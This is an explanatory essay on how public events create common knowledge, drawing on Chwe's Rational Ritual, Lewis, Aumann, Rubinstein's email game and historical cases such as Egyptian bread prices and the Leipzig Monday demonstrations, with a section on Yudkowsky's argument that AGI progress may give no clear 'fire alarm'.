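# How public events and broadcasts create common knowledge, and which AI events could do so

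## Coordination problems and common knowledge

In philosophy and economics, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This matters because people often want to act only if others act too. Someone who would join a protest of fifty thousand, but not a protest of fifty, has to guess how many others will come, while they are guessing whether she will. Besides hearing the call to protest, each person needs reason to think that the others heard it too, and that they have reason to think she did.

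In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the game theorist Michael Chwe argued that ceremonies, rallies and mass broadcasts meet this need. They carry a message to an audience and also let each member know what the others know.

### Two people on a bus

Chwe explains the point with two co-workers, here called Ruth and Dan, who ride the same bus home. One day the crowd on the bus separates them, leaving Ruth near the front door and Dan near the back, where he catches only glimpses of her. Before their usual stop, an acquaintance on the sidewalk shouts to them both to come and have a drink. Each would like the drink but cares mainly about the other's company. When the doors open, they have to decide separately whether to get off.

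Suppose that Dan hears the shout, looks for Ruth and cannot find her. She may be asleep, or she may have heard it too. Even if she did, and both of them know about the invitation, the plan fails because Dan cannot tell whether she heard, so he stays on.

Suppose Dan also sees Ruth raise her head at the shout and look around for him, but can't tell whether she finds him. He now knows that she heard it, but she will get off only if she expects him to, and if she hasn't spotted him, she has no reason to think he heard it. Dan stays on the bus because he doesn't know whether she knows that he heard the shout.

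Adding another level of knowledge to the example removes one doubt but leaves another. Suppose Ruth did see Dan watching her, but he didn't notice that she had. She now knows that he heard and that he saw her look up. But she can also tell that he didn't notice her seeing him, so she can work out what he is worrying about, predict that he will stay, and stay herself.

Eye contact gets Dan and Ruth off the bus. If they are looking at each other when the shout comes, each sees the other hear it, sees the other seeing this, and so on. In practice, people don't work through these levels one by one, because a single glance establishes them all.

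How much Ruth and Dan need to know about each other depends on what they want. If the person on the sidewalk had been Ruth's boyfriend, she would have got off to join him whatever Dan did. Dan would then need to know only that she had heard, and it would not matter whether she knew that Dan had heard too.

### The basic terms

Ruth and Dan face a *coordination problem*, a situation in which each person wants to act only if enough others act too. A protest against a government is the standard larger example, because a bigger crowd makes success more likely and arrest less likely. The protesters don't need to share a goal, as long as each becomes more willing to join as the crowd grows. Chwe imagines militants who will march with a handful of others, moderates who will march once it seems reasonable, and hangers-on who just like big crowds. People can also face a coordination problem while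 disagreeing about what to coordinate on. In an example Chwe borrows, many Ghanaians would like a common indigenous national language but differ over which one.

A *free-rider problem* is a situation in which each person prefers to leave the effort to others, whatever the others do. Herders who share a field all want it to stay green, but each gains by letting his own animals overgraze. Saving the field requires changing the herders' incentives, for instance with fines or through repeated dealings in which a herder who cheats loses the others' cooperation later. A coordination problem can be solved by changing only what people expect of one another. The distinction matters for public events because they can change expectations while leaving incentives as they were. An announcement that the field is dying, even if all the herders hear it together, gives none of them a reason to hold back.

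Real cases are often mixed, and scholars disagree about how to classify them. Many writers use "collective action problem" to mean only free-rider problems, while others hold that political protest is better described as a coordination problem. Chwe adds that fines themselves depend on coordination, since people will usually help punish a cheat only if others do too.

A fact is *mutual knowledge* in a group when everyone knows it, even if they don't know that the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. Then one student says aloud that the instructor will be late again. No one has learned anything new about the instructor, but the fact is now *common knowledge*. Similarly, an email can reach the same people by carbon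 copy or blind carbon copy, but only carbon copy shows each recipient who else received it.

Mutual knowledge can last a long time, sometimes because people work to keep it from becoming common knowledge. Chwe retells the story of an accountant whose colleagues all knew she was a lesbian, and who knew that her boss knew. She brought a male escort to the firm's evening out while her partner stayed home, so everyone could go on acting as if nobody knew.

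*Pluralistic ignorance* occurs when many people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. In a 1972 survey that Chwe cites, 15 percent of white Americans favored racial segregation, but 72 percent believed that most whites in their area favored it. White opponents of segregation would, on average, have greatly underestimated how many allies they had.

These concepts predate Chwe. David Hume had argued by 1740 that people can coordinate only if they know what to expect of one another. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the problem its modern form in 1960 with a set of puzzles. In one, a couple lose each other in a department store, and each must go where the other will think of going. In another, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, two players win a prize if both name heads or both name tails. The philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling's work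 in 1969 to explain social conventions, and wrote what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) supplied a mathematical definition that game theorists took up. Chwe then applied the idea to ritual, which most earlier writers had explained by the meaning of a ceremony or the emotion it stirs.

### Bread in Egypt

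Egyptian governments have subsidized bread for decades, and Chwe uses their pricing to show how everyone can notice something without knowing that others have noticed it too. In his account, major riots broke out when President Anwar Sadat tried to raise the price of a loaf in 1977. Later governments gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Each buyer could notice that her own loaf was lighter or tasted different, but she could not easily tell how many other people had noticed. Anyone who hears an announced price, however, can assume that the whole country has heard it too.

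The history is more complicated, though much of it supports him. According to *The Egyptian Food Subsidy System*, a study from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), the price increases of January 1977 did not apply to baladi bread, the cheap loaf that most Egyptians live on. They applied to cooking gas, gasoline, rice, tea, cigarettes and fino bread, which contains more refined flour and went up by 50 percent. Riots broke out, mainly in Cairo and Alexandria, and ended only when the government withdrew the subsidy cuts on January 20.

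After that the government made its changes quietly. It cut the baladi loaf from 168 grams to 160 in 1984 and to 130 in 1991, and later added maize flour in some areas. It also raised the price. In 1984 it introduced a better loaf at two piasters alongside the old one at one piaster, let the old loaf become scarcer and worse, and then stopped making it. The Christian Science Monitor's *When it comes to eating bread, Egyptians don't loaf around* describes the same method in an earlier move from half a piaster to one. The price reached five piasters in 1989, again without protest, and stayed there while the loaf kept shrinking, to 110 grams and then to 90 by 2020, as the Oman Observer's *'How will we live?'* reports.

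The open increases brought riots and the quiet ones did not, which fits Chwe's account but also fits other explanations. According to the IFPRI study, the officials who designed the gradual approach assumed that people would not feel a sharp drop in their living standards if the change came slowly. Their reasoning was about what each buyer perceives, not what buyers know about one another. The 1977 package was also large and sudden, and many Egyptians thought it unfair after the government had promised them prosperity. A smaller and fairer package might have passed peacefully even with full publicity.

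A later episode, however, suggests that common knowledge of a grievance may not be enough to produce protest. In June 2024 the government openly quadrupled the price of the baladi loaf, from 5 piasters to 20, the first increase since 1989, according to IFPRI's *Egypt increases price of subsidized bread for the first time since 1989*. No buyer could doubt that other buyers knew. But Timothy Kaldas, an analyst interviewed by Reuters, acknowledged that people might not demonstrate, given a crackdown on dissent and a ban on most public protests. Someone can be certain that her neighbors share her anger and still expect them to stay home out of fear.

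### The fire alarm that AI may lack

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, brought common knowledge into the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work. Some people had said that it was too early to work on the dangers and that they would start when AGI was closer. Yudkowsky asked them how they would all know that the time had come.

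He began with an experiment, published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out questionnaires while smoke seeped into the room. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Bystander Apathy* reports that 75 percent of subjects who sat alone reported the smoke. When three real subjects sat together, anyone reported it only 38 percent of the time, and a subject seated with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10 percent of the time. If the three real subjects had acted independently, each as likely to report the smoke as a person alone, at least one of them would have reported it about 98 percent of the time.

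Yudkowsky attributed this to pluralistic ignorance. Each student tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, and sees only other people trying to look calm. He then argued that visible smoke is a more reliable sign of fire than a ringing alarm, because most alarms are false. Yet people walk out when they hear an alarm and sit still when they see smoke. If they were hesitating because they doubted there was a fire, they should do the reverse. He concluded that they are afraid of looking foolish, and that an alarm helps by making it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable.

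The experiment supports the first half of this better than the second. It shows that people are less likely to act when others are present, but they may also hold back because each hopes that someone else will deal with the problem, which *Bystander Apathy* itself lists as a separate cause. Katja Grace (2021) points out that Latané and Darley leaned toward another explanation, that a person among relaxed people may not interpret the smoke as dangerous. If they were right, clearer evidence would have some of the effect that Yudkowsky attributes to social permission. His comparison with alarms rests on everyday observation, which Grace disputes.

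Yudkowsky predicted that striking results would keep appearing on the way to AGI, but that each would be open to argument, so none would serve as a fire alarm. He reasoned that the first impressive tasks machines master tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but they mostly learned that a machine could play superb chess using methods that carried over to little else. Skeptics can make the same argument about the next milestone, and they will sometimes be right.

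Yudkowsky thought the signs that prominent researchers said they were waiting for would not help either. The researchers would believe AGI was near once they could see how to build it with their existing tools, once their own work stopped feeling difficult, or once a machine impressed them in conversation. He expected such signs to appear at the very end, too late to serve as a warning. Machines can now converse fluently, and people still disagree about what this means for the future.

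His argument is about technical milestones, which people mostly come across separately and interpret for themselves. It does not obviously extend to things people do deliberately in front of one another. Fire alarms are themselves installed deliberately, so that a building's occupants don't have to agree on what smoke means.

Even a perfect alarm would move only people who are willing to act if others do. A researcher who would voice her worries if her colleagues voiced theirs is in Dan's position on the bus, and so is a company that would slow down if its rivals did. A company that prefers to press ahead whatever its rivals do is in the herder's position, and common knowledge will not stop it. Could a public event serve as the alarm for those who are waiting for one another?

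## How a public event produces common knowledge

A public event can serve as that alarm only if it gives each witness reason to believe an endless series of things about the others. David Lewis explained in 1969 how a single observation can provide all of these reasons.

### Lewis's basis

Lewis started from something that people observe openly, which he called a *basis* for common knowledge. In the example of the late instructor, the basis is a student's remark, spoken aloud in class. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading of Lewis, the remark makes the instructor's lateness common knowledge under these conditions:

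- Everyone in the class knows that the student made the remark.
- Anyone who knows that she made it can tell that everyone else knows it too.
- Anyone who knows that she made it can conclude that the instructor will be late.
- The students know that they reason alike, so each expects the others to draw the same conclusions from the remark that she does.

Maya, a member of the class, heard the remark, so she concludes that the instructor will be late. She can tell that everyone else heard it, and she expects them to reason as she does, so she also concludes that everyone knows the instructor will be late. She drew this second conclusion from the remark too, so she can expect everyone else to draw it. She then knows that everyone knows that everyone knows the instructor will be late, and she can repeat the step any number of times.

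The series stops if any condition fails. A blind-copied email fails the second condition. An announcement in a language that some listeners may not speak fails the last, because even if all of them happen to understand it, none can be sure that the others did.

Lewis meant these levels to describe what people have reason to believe, whether or not they work through each one. He later regretted the word "knowledge," because his account allows what people commonly believe to be false. In an example that Chwe quotes, one friend tells another a story about people who lost each other in the subway and met again at Charles Street. If the two friends then lose each other in the same way, both may head for Charles Street, whether or not the story was true.

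### Aumann's definition

Robert Aumann's 1976 definition provides a way to check whether people have common knowledge. Each way the world might be is called a *state*. Each person has a *partition*, which sorts the states into groups, with two states in the same group if she can't tell them apart. An event, such as "Ruth is awake," is the set of states in which it happens. A person knows that an event has happened if it happens in every state she can't tell apart from the real one.

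The test for common knowledge starts at the real state and moves to any state that someone in the group can't tell apart from it. Each further step leads to a state that someone, perhaps a different person, can't tell apart from the previous one. The event is common knowledge if it happens in every state that these steps can reach, so a single path to a state where it doesn't happen rules out common knowledge. Such a two-step path, for example, might mean that for all Ruth knows, Dan thinks the event may not have happened.

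In this framework, an event is public if it can't happen without everyone knowing that it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this definition to Paul Milgrom (1981). Anything a group commonly knows follows from some public event.

Aumann's and Lewis's definitions may not be equivalent. Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden argued in 2003 that they are irreconcilable, because Lewis was concerned with how one observation gives people reason to believe something else, and lists of states leave this out. Aumann's test can show that a group has common knowledge, but not how the group acquired it.

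### Three muddy children

A well-known puzzle shows how an announcement can change what people can infer even when they all already know its content. The usual version is about muddy children, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses diners with barbecue sauce on their faces.

Cathy, Jennifer and Mark come in from the garden with muddy faces. Each can see the other two faces but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you is muddy." He then repeatedly asks anyone who knows that their own face is muddy to step forward. Nobody moves the first two times he asks, but all three step forward the third time.

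The children already knew that at least one of them was muddy before their father said so, because each could see two muddy faces. They also knew that the others knew it, because Cathy, for instance, could see that Jennifer was looking at Mark's muddy face.

The children lacked the next level of knowledge. Cathy can't see her own face, so for all she knows it is clean. If it were, Jennifer would see one clean face and one muddy one, and for all Jennifer knew, her own would be clean too. If both girls were clean, Mark would see no mud and might think that nobody was muddy. So Cathy does not know that Jennifer knows that Mark knows that at least one child is muddy. In Aumann's terms, three steps lead from the real state, where all three are muddy, to the state where none is.

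The announcement rules out, for everyone at once, the state in which all three faces are clean, leaving seven of the eight possible combinations. If exactly one child were muddy, that child would see two clean faces and step forward at the first request. Nobody does, so the three combinations with one muddy face drop out, leaving four. If exactly two were muddy, each of them would see only one muddy face, realize that their own face must be muddy too, and step forward at the second request. Nobody does, so three more combinations drop out, leaving only the one in which all three children are muddy.

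If the father had whispered the same words to each child in secret, none of them would have learned anything, and they would have stood still however often he asked. The children also have to see one another standing still, so that each time nobody moves is another public event. They also have to trust one another's logic, because if Cathy suspects that Jennifer is slow at puzzles, she can't infer much from Jennifer not moving.

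### The bus ride as a game

The children only have to work something out, but Ruth and Dan, the co-workers on the bus, also have to decide what to do. In an appendix to his book, Chwe models their situation as a small game. Having the drink together is worth 6 to each of them, staying on the bus is worth 4 whatever the other does, and getting off alone is worth 0. In each cell below, Ruth's payoff comes first.

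| | Dan gets off | Dan stays on |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth gets off** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **Ruth stays on** | 4, 0 | 4, 4 |

Chwe assumes that each of the two riders is as likely to be awake as asleep when the acquaintance shouts, which gives four equally likely states. A sleeper doesn't hear the shout and stays on the bus.

Suppose they are facing each other. When both are awake, each can see that the other is, and neither can mistake this state for any other, so it is common knowledge that both are awake and have heard. Two outcomes are then stable: both get off and receive 6 if each expects the other to get off, and both stay and receive 4 if each expects the other to stay. Common knowledge therefore allows them to coordinate but doesn't guarantee that they will.

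Suppose instead that Ruth is facing away from Dan, so that he can see her but she can't see him. When both are awake, both hear the shout, and Dan knows that Ruth has heard it. But Ruth thinks there is an even chance that Dan is asleep. If she gets off, she has at best an even chance of getting 6 or 0, which averages 3. Staying is worth 4, so she stays. Dan can work this out, so he stays too. This is the only stable outcome, so they never get off together.

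This result depends on the numbers, though. Ruth would get off if she thought Dan was at least two-thirds likely to join her, since two-thirds of 6 is 4. If passengers were awake three-quarters of the time, getting off would be worth 4.5 to her on average. Both could then get off even though Ruth can't see Dan and they lack common knowledge that both are awake.

### Endless layers and lost messages

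Some critics doubt that anyone ever has common knowledge, because few people can follow "she knows that he knows that she knows" for more than two or three layers, let alone infinitely many. Lewis's distinction between having reason to believe something and actually thinking it largely answers this objection.

The philosopher Harvey Lederman raised a harder problem in 2018, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes. He concluded that people never have common knowledge and that they coordinate without it. In his example, Alice and Bob look together at a toy sailboat whose mast is 300 centimeters tall. They seem to have common knowledge that it is taller than 100 centimeters. But eyesight is imprecise, so for all Alice knows, the mast looks 299 centimeters tall to Bob. If it did, then for all Bob knew, it would look 298 centimeters tall to Alice, and so on. Enough of these steps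 lead to a mast of 100 centimeters, so Alice and Bob don't have common knowledge that it is taller than that.

D. Immerman replied in 2021 that the chain often has a gap. For example, if Alice and Bob knew that thieves had taken every boat with a mast between 100 and 300 centimeters, they would never consider those heights. An announcement at a meeting may have a similar gap, since people usually either hear it clearly or don't hear it at all.

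Even people with perfect eyesight and unlimited reasoning ability would need a reliable way to communicate. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 how much can go wrong if their messages occasionally get lost. In the encyclopedia's version of his *electronic mail game*, Lizzi and Joanna want to eat together at whichever branch of a restaurant their favorite chef, Aldo, is cooking at that day. He is at branch A with probability 0.51 and at branch B with probability 0.49. Meeting where Aldo is cooking is worth 2 to each of them. Any other outcome is worth 0, except that a woman who goes to B alone loses 4, because the headwaiter won't validate her parking ticket.

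Lizzi knows where Aldo is, but Joanna doesn't. If they can't communicate, the best they can do is always go to A, which is worth 1.02 on average. If Aldo's whereabouts were common knowledge, they could follow him and get 2 every time.

They arrange for Lizzi's computer to email Joanna only if Aldo is at B. Joanna's computer will confirm automatically, Lizzi's will confirm the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost. Every message that arrives adds a layer of knowledge. After five or six messages, they would seem to have all the assurance they could want.

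Rubinstein proved that they will still both go to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives the opening steps of his argument, which starts from the case with no messages. When Aldo is at A, Lizzi sends nothing and goes to A, since she can't do better at B. If Joanna has received nothing, either Aldo is at A (probability 0.51) or he is at B and the email got lost (probability 0.0049). She is about 99 percent sure that he is at A, so she goes there.

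Now suppose that Aldo is at B and Lizzi has emailed Joanna but received no confirmation. Either the email or the confirmation got lost. The email is slightly more likely to have got lost, because the confirmation could get lost only if the email arrived. If the email got lost, Joanna is on her way to A. Lizzi stands to gain 2 or lose 4 by going to B, so she would go there only if she thought Joanna was at least two-thirds likely to be there. The probability is just under one-half, so she goes to A, even though she knows that Aldo isn't there.

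Joanna is in the same position if she has received the email and confirmed it but heard nothing more. Either her confirmation was lost, in which case Lizzi is going to A, or Lizzi's reply was lost. The first is again slightly more likely, so Joanna goes to A. The same reasoning applies however many messages get through. Whoever is waiting for a reply thinks it slightly more likely than not that their last message was lost, in which case the other person is going to A, so they go to A too.

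Rubinstein himself found this hard to square with how people would behave, because he was sure most would go to B after seventeen messages. He noted that mathematical induction doesn't seem to be part of everyday reasoning. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson showed in 2001 that if sending messages or paying attention to them lowers the players' payoffs, long strings of confirmations don't arise or people ignore them. Lederman attributed the result to the assumption that both players are perfectly rational and have common knowledge of their rationality. If one of them thinks it likely enough that the other would go to B even against her own interest, a few messages are enough.

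*Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2000) showed that the problem two people have with email can also arise among larger numbers of people who meet in public but never all together. A series of separate public meetings may therefore fail to create the common knowledge that a single meeting of everyone would.

### Common p-belief

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a weaker standard in 1989, and Chwe uses it to answer the objection that common knowledge is an impossible ideal. An event is *common p-belief* in a group when everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks so, and so on. In his example, Chwe sets p at 90 percent.

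How confident people need to be that others will join them depends on what they stand to gain and lose. Suppose two employees are each thinking of complaining about their manager. If both complain, each gains 4. One who complains alone loses 6, and one who keeps quiet gets 0. If *q* is the probability that the other will complain, then complaining is worth 4*q* − 6(1 − *q*) on average, or 10*q* − 6, which is zero when *q* is 0.6. Each employee will therefore complain if she thinks the other is at least 60 percent likely to do so.

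Suppose the manager loses his temper at a staff meeting. Both employees see it, and each thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the other did. If each expects anyone who saw it to complain, then complaining is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6, or 3. Suppose instead that each learns of the outburst from a private message and thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the other got one. Complaining is now worth 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 6, or −3, so both keep quiet, even though both still know what the manager did.

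Confidence stays at 90 percent from one layer to the next. It isn't multiplied by 0.9 each time, which would leave about 35 percent after ten layers. An employee who saw the outburst is 90 percent sure that her colleague saw it too. She also knows that a colleague who saw it would be 90 percent sure about her. So she is 90 percent sure that her colleague is 90 percent sure, and every further layer gives the same figure, because the only doubt at any layer is whether the other person was watching.

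Even so, 0.9 doesn't guarantee that they will complain. If each expects the other to do nothing, both keep quiet, and neither has a reason to change her mind. An employee who saw the outburst needs to think that a colleague who also saw it is at least two-thirds likely to complain, because two-thirds of 0.9 is the required 0.6. After the private message, the probability that her colleague complains can't reach 0.6, because even a colleague certain to complain if she got the message is only 30 percent likely to have got it.

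People need more confidence when the stakes are higher. If complaining alone meant a loss of 36 instead of 6, perhaps because the manager could fire a lone complainer, each employee would have to be 90 percent sure of the other, and the staff meeting would only just be public enough. The size of the group matters too. If each of twenty people has a 0.9 chance of seeing an event, independently of the rest, someone who sees it can be only about 14 percent sure that all nineteen others did, but almost certain that most of them did. A plan that needs everybody is therefore much more likely to fail than one that needs only a majority.

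Common p-belief also helps explain what went wrong for Lizzi and Joanna, who can do better without the automatic replies, as Monderer and Samet showed. Lizzi sends one email and expects no answer, and Joanna goes to B if it arrives. Lizzi can be 99 percent sure that it has, so going to B is worth 1.94 to her on average. The confirmations caused the problem because once Lizzi was expecting one, its absence gave her a reason to doubt that her email had arrived.

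Another remedy is for a mediator to inform both players in the same way. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* shows that the players can then coordinate without long chains of knowledge, provided that messages rarely fail. If a mediator emailed both women and each email had an independent 1 percent chance of getting lost, a woman who received hers could be 99 percent sure that the other had too. A broadcast similarly reaches people directly, so nobody's confidence depends on a chain of replies.

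### How people recognize publicity

People often have to recognize in an instant that an event is public, and they don't usually calculate any of these probabilities. In *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, Clark and Marshall examine this problem in conversation, where a speaker who mentions "the dog" needs to know which dog the listener will think of. They argue that people rely on rules of thumb. If two people are in a suitable situation and each can assume that the other is rational, they can infer the whole endless series at once.

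In-Mind's *How on Earth Do People Understand Each Other in Everyday Conversation?* describes two of these rules. Under *physical co-presence*, people who are together and attending to the same part of their surroundings assume that they share whatever both perceive. If a stranger walks past two friends, neither has to describe him to the other. Under *linguistic co-presence*, people assume that they share whatever has already come up in their conversation. People can also share knowledge without sharing any experience, simply by belonging to the same community. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the examples of dentists and French Canadians. A dentist can assume that another dentist she has never met knows a good deal about dentistry.

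Rules of thumb can mislead people in unfamiliar settings. Chwe describes a video link at a Rank Xerox research laboratory that gave each person a camera and a screen. A psychologist there was changing for jujitsu at the same time as a male colleague, who had hung his jacket over his lens. She couldn't see him, so she assumed that he couldn't see her and forgot that her own camera was on. She had relied on a rule that usually holds in person, that if you can't see someone, they can't see you. Her mistake didn't come from confusion about what each of them knew about the other's knowledge. The laboratory then added a monitor that showed people their own outgoing picture, but they still couldn't tell when anyone was looking at it.

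People may recognize that an event is public without drawing conclusions about what others know. They might respond to the public signal directly, as corals do when they release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without any idea of what other corals know. Earlier experiments found that people coordinated more readily after public messages than after private ones, but could not rule out such a direct response. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, therefore asked people what they thought the witnesses of an event believed about one another.

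In their first study, 60 participants each read three short stories. In one version of one story, Edward and his neighbor Sally are talking and watering their shared garden when a car crashes in front of them. Other participants read a version in which Edward sees the crash without Sally, and her roommate phones to tell her about it and that Edward saw it. Sally then knows that Edward knows about the crash, but he doesn't know that she does. In a third version, the roommate also tells Edward about the phone call, so each knows that the other knows. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how certain they were that Edward held various beliefs, from the simple belief that a car had crashed to beliefs with six layers of "she knows that I know."

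When the crash was public, the average rating was 87.7 percent for the simple belief, 76.2 for two layers, 74.1 for four and 72.5 for six. An ideal reasoner would have given the highest rating every time. Participants' ratings were lower than that, but they barely fell between two layers and six. In the other versions, participants were much less willing to say that Edward held the deeper beliefs.

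Nobody can rate an endless series, so De Freitas and colleagues used an indirect test. They showed participants a sentence with eighteen layers and the opinions of three commentators, all of whom found the sentence hard to think about. One commentator thought Edward and Sally would share the knowledge however many layers the sentence had, another thought they would not, and the third thought there was no way to tell. When the event was public, 63.3 percent of participants judged beliefs of any depth to be justified. When the information was asymmetrical, 23.3 percent did, although such beliefs were not justified in that case.

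The second study, with 57 participants, used cartoons in case the wording of the stories had been the obstacle. The cartoons showed two security guards seeing a student spill coffee in a library. When the guards could also see each other, 89.5 percent of participants accepted beliefs of any depth, compared with 17.5 percent when bookshelves blocked the guards' view of each other.

Participants made two kinds of error. In what the authors call *recursion collapse*, people lose track of the layers of belief and become less confident, even when the event justifies every layer. In *recursion extrapolation*, they assume that others share knowledge that is private or only partly shared. Even when neither guard could see the other, participants' average confidence in the deeper beliefs was between 30 and 36 percent, when it should have been at the bottom of the scale. Two of the three authors made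 this second error while designing the research, and the third caught it. Outside the laboratory, a person who makes it may act believing that others are ready to join her, then find that they never knew she was waiting for them.

The results fit the idea that people treat a public event as grounds for believing whatever layers they need. But the samples were small, and the patterns that De Freitas and colleagues tested for explained only about 30 percent of the variation among individual answers. The participants were also judging fictional characters and had nothing at stake. The public scenes involved two people close enough to see or hear each other. Someone in a crowd can see only the people nearby, and someone watching television at home can't see the rest of the audience, so both need other clues to who else is paying attention.

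## Ceremonies, rallies and the visibility of the audience

Rulers and rebels both have reason to supply those clues. Chwe treats obeying an authority as a coordination problem, since each person is more willing to support a ruler the more others do. The support needn't be sincere. He quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that if everyone in a group believes the rest will obey a man who claims to be in charge, everyone will obey him. A ruler therefore needs occasions on which subjects see one another submit. Rebels also have to solve a coordination problem, so they need occasions where discontented people can see that others refuse to obey too.

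The anthropologist Abner Cohen described Friday midday prayer in Islam as both a show of allegiance to the existing political order and an ideal moment to start a rebellion, because all the men of the community are there.

The same need exists in private life. Part of being married is that other people see you as a couple, so wedding guests have to know that the other guests know about the marriage. "You'd never have a wedding by just sending a fax to everybody," Chwe told The New York Times in *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities* (2002).

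### Progresses, circles, chants and dances

A royal progress is a monarch's ceremonial tour of the realm. It reaches more people than could stand in one place by taking the ceremony to one crowd after another. A villager sees her neighbors watching the king go by, and she knows that people farther along the road have seen him or soon will. Chwe adds that a receiving line or a mass pilgrimage has the same effect, with the audience moving instead of the monarch. In a favorable review of Chwe, the economist Vincent Crawford called such overlapping audiences the only substitute medieval society had for a mass ceremony.

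Morris's result suggests that the royal progress was an imperfect substitute for a single assembly, because the crowds never all met together. A progress comes closer if everyone along the route already knows where the king is going.

A large group comes closest to eye contact when its members form a circle facing inward. In prehistoric villages of what is now the southwestern United States, people probably sat facing one another in kivas, round ritual rooms built partly underground. The architect Edward Durrell Stone arranged the seats of the Fort Worth city hall in concentric circles so that members of the public could see one another as well as the council. Organizers of festivals during the French Revolution favored amphitheaters, partly for the same reason.

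A circle is also a symbol of unity, so it is hard to tell whether the symbolism matters or the fact that people can see one another. Chwe finds a clue in the churches that the revolutionaries turned into temples. The historian Mona Ozouf thought the new statues mattered less than the flags, hangings and foliage that closed off the side chapels and transepts, leaving a space that people could see at a glance.

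Repetition in ritual speech makes each listener more likely to get the message. Listeners also notice the repetition, so each can be more confident that the others got it. Suppose each listener has a one in five chance of missing a line each time it is spoken. After hearing it once, a listener can be 80 percent sure that her neighbor heard it. After hearing it three times, she can be over 99 percent sure, if the lapses are independent. Fixed wording also helps, because someone who listens only to the end of a familiar chant still knows what others heard at the beginning. When a community repeats a rite unchanged every year, young people can also be confident of what older people heard in the past.

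The anthropologist Maurice Bloch explained fixed wording differently. He thought it gives a ritual authority by leaving listeners no way to reply: "You cannot argue with a song." The two explanations are compatible, but they have different implications for an audience whose members can't see or hear one another. Fixed wording would still keep each listener from replying, as Bloch described, but much of the effect Chwe described would be lost.

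Group dancing lets participants continuously check whether the others are paying attention. Someone sitting in a circle may look attentive while daydreaming, but a dancer who loses interest breaks the pattern, and everyone notices. As long as the pattern holds, each dancer knows that the others are following.

People can also show one another their consent outside ceremonies. The French revolutionaries introduced the metric system and a calendar with ten-day weeks, which historians have read as propaganda or as an expression of the revolution's philosophy. Chwe points out that adopting new measures is a coordination problem, since nobody wants to be the only trader using them. A shopper who didn't know how many of her neighbors supported the new government could see that they had accepted its weights.

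Most of this evidence consists of examples that suit the theory. Crawford still finds them persuasive, arguing that common knowledge is so hard to produce that institutions which achieve it often have no other plausible reason for their design. The festivals don't support this argument, because their organizers had another reason to like circles, which can grow as more spectators arrive. In another review of Chwe, from 2002, Juliette Rouchier objected that he can only explain his cases after the fact and can't be sure that he has covered all the relevant ones. A fairer test would start from a broad sample of rituals and count how many prevent participants from seeing one another.

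### Close friends and acquaintances

People also learn about one another through their friends. Sociologists call a tie between close friends a *strong link* and a tie between acquaintances a *weak link*. News travels slowly along strong links because a person's close friends are often close friends with each other, so it keeps reaching people who have already heard it. Chwe compares two networks of thirty people in which everyone gets information from three others. After four steps, each person in the weak-link network has heard from almost everyone, while each person in the strong-link network has heard from only about a third of the group.

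The sociologist Doug McAdam studied volunteers for Freedom Summer, a 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi. He found that people with a strong link to another potential participant were more likely to take part, while weak links made no difference. This suggests that joint action requires more than spreading news, because if news were enough, acquaintances should matter more than friends.

Chwe explains this with four people, here called Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dov, each of whom will protest only if at least three people do. Each tells their friends about this condition but knows nothing about people who aren't their friends.

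Suppose the friendships form a square, in which Ana and Cleo are each friends with Ben and Dov, but not with each other, and Ben and Dov aren't friends either. Ana knows that she, Ben and Dov would all be willing to protest as a group of three, but she knows nothing about Cleo. If Cleo were unwilling to protest at all, Ben would know of only two willing people, himself and Ana, and would stay home. Ana therefore can't count on Ben or, for the same reason, on Dov. All four are in this position, so nobody protests, although everyone knows that enough people are willing.

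Now suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are all friends with one another, and Dov is friends only with Cleo. There are still four friendships. But Ana knows that Ben and Cleo are willing, and she knows that they know this about each other. Ben and Cleo each know the same about the other two, so the three can protest together. Dov stays home because he knows only that Cleo is willing.

The square fails partly because its members talk only about themselves. If Ben reliably told Ana what Cleo had said, and all four knew that friends passed on what they heard, they could protest too. Close-knit groups need this relaying less, which is an advantage when talking is dangerous.

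McAdam's own explanation was that close friends have more influence over one another. Chwe accepts that this may be true, but his example shows that friends can have an advantage even if they only exchange information. To test this, he suggests that surveys of protesters, which usually ask whether their friends took part, also ask whether those friends knew one another. If common knowledge matters, three friends who know one another should do more to draw someone in than three who don't. In his 2008 review of the book, Wenzel Matiaske found this part among the most interesting but too brief.

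### Mondays in Leipzig

From 1982, the Nikolai Church in Leipzig, East Germany, held prayers for peace every Monday from 5 to 6 p.m. By the middle of 1989, people in the city knew that a crowd would come out of that church and several others at about six. Small groups of friends met in the center on Monday afternoons and joined them. Announcing a demonstration would have been dangerous, but nobody had to, because everyone could expect others to think of the same place and time. Schelling's couple, separated in a department store, can find each other in the same way, by each going to the obvious place.

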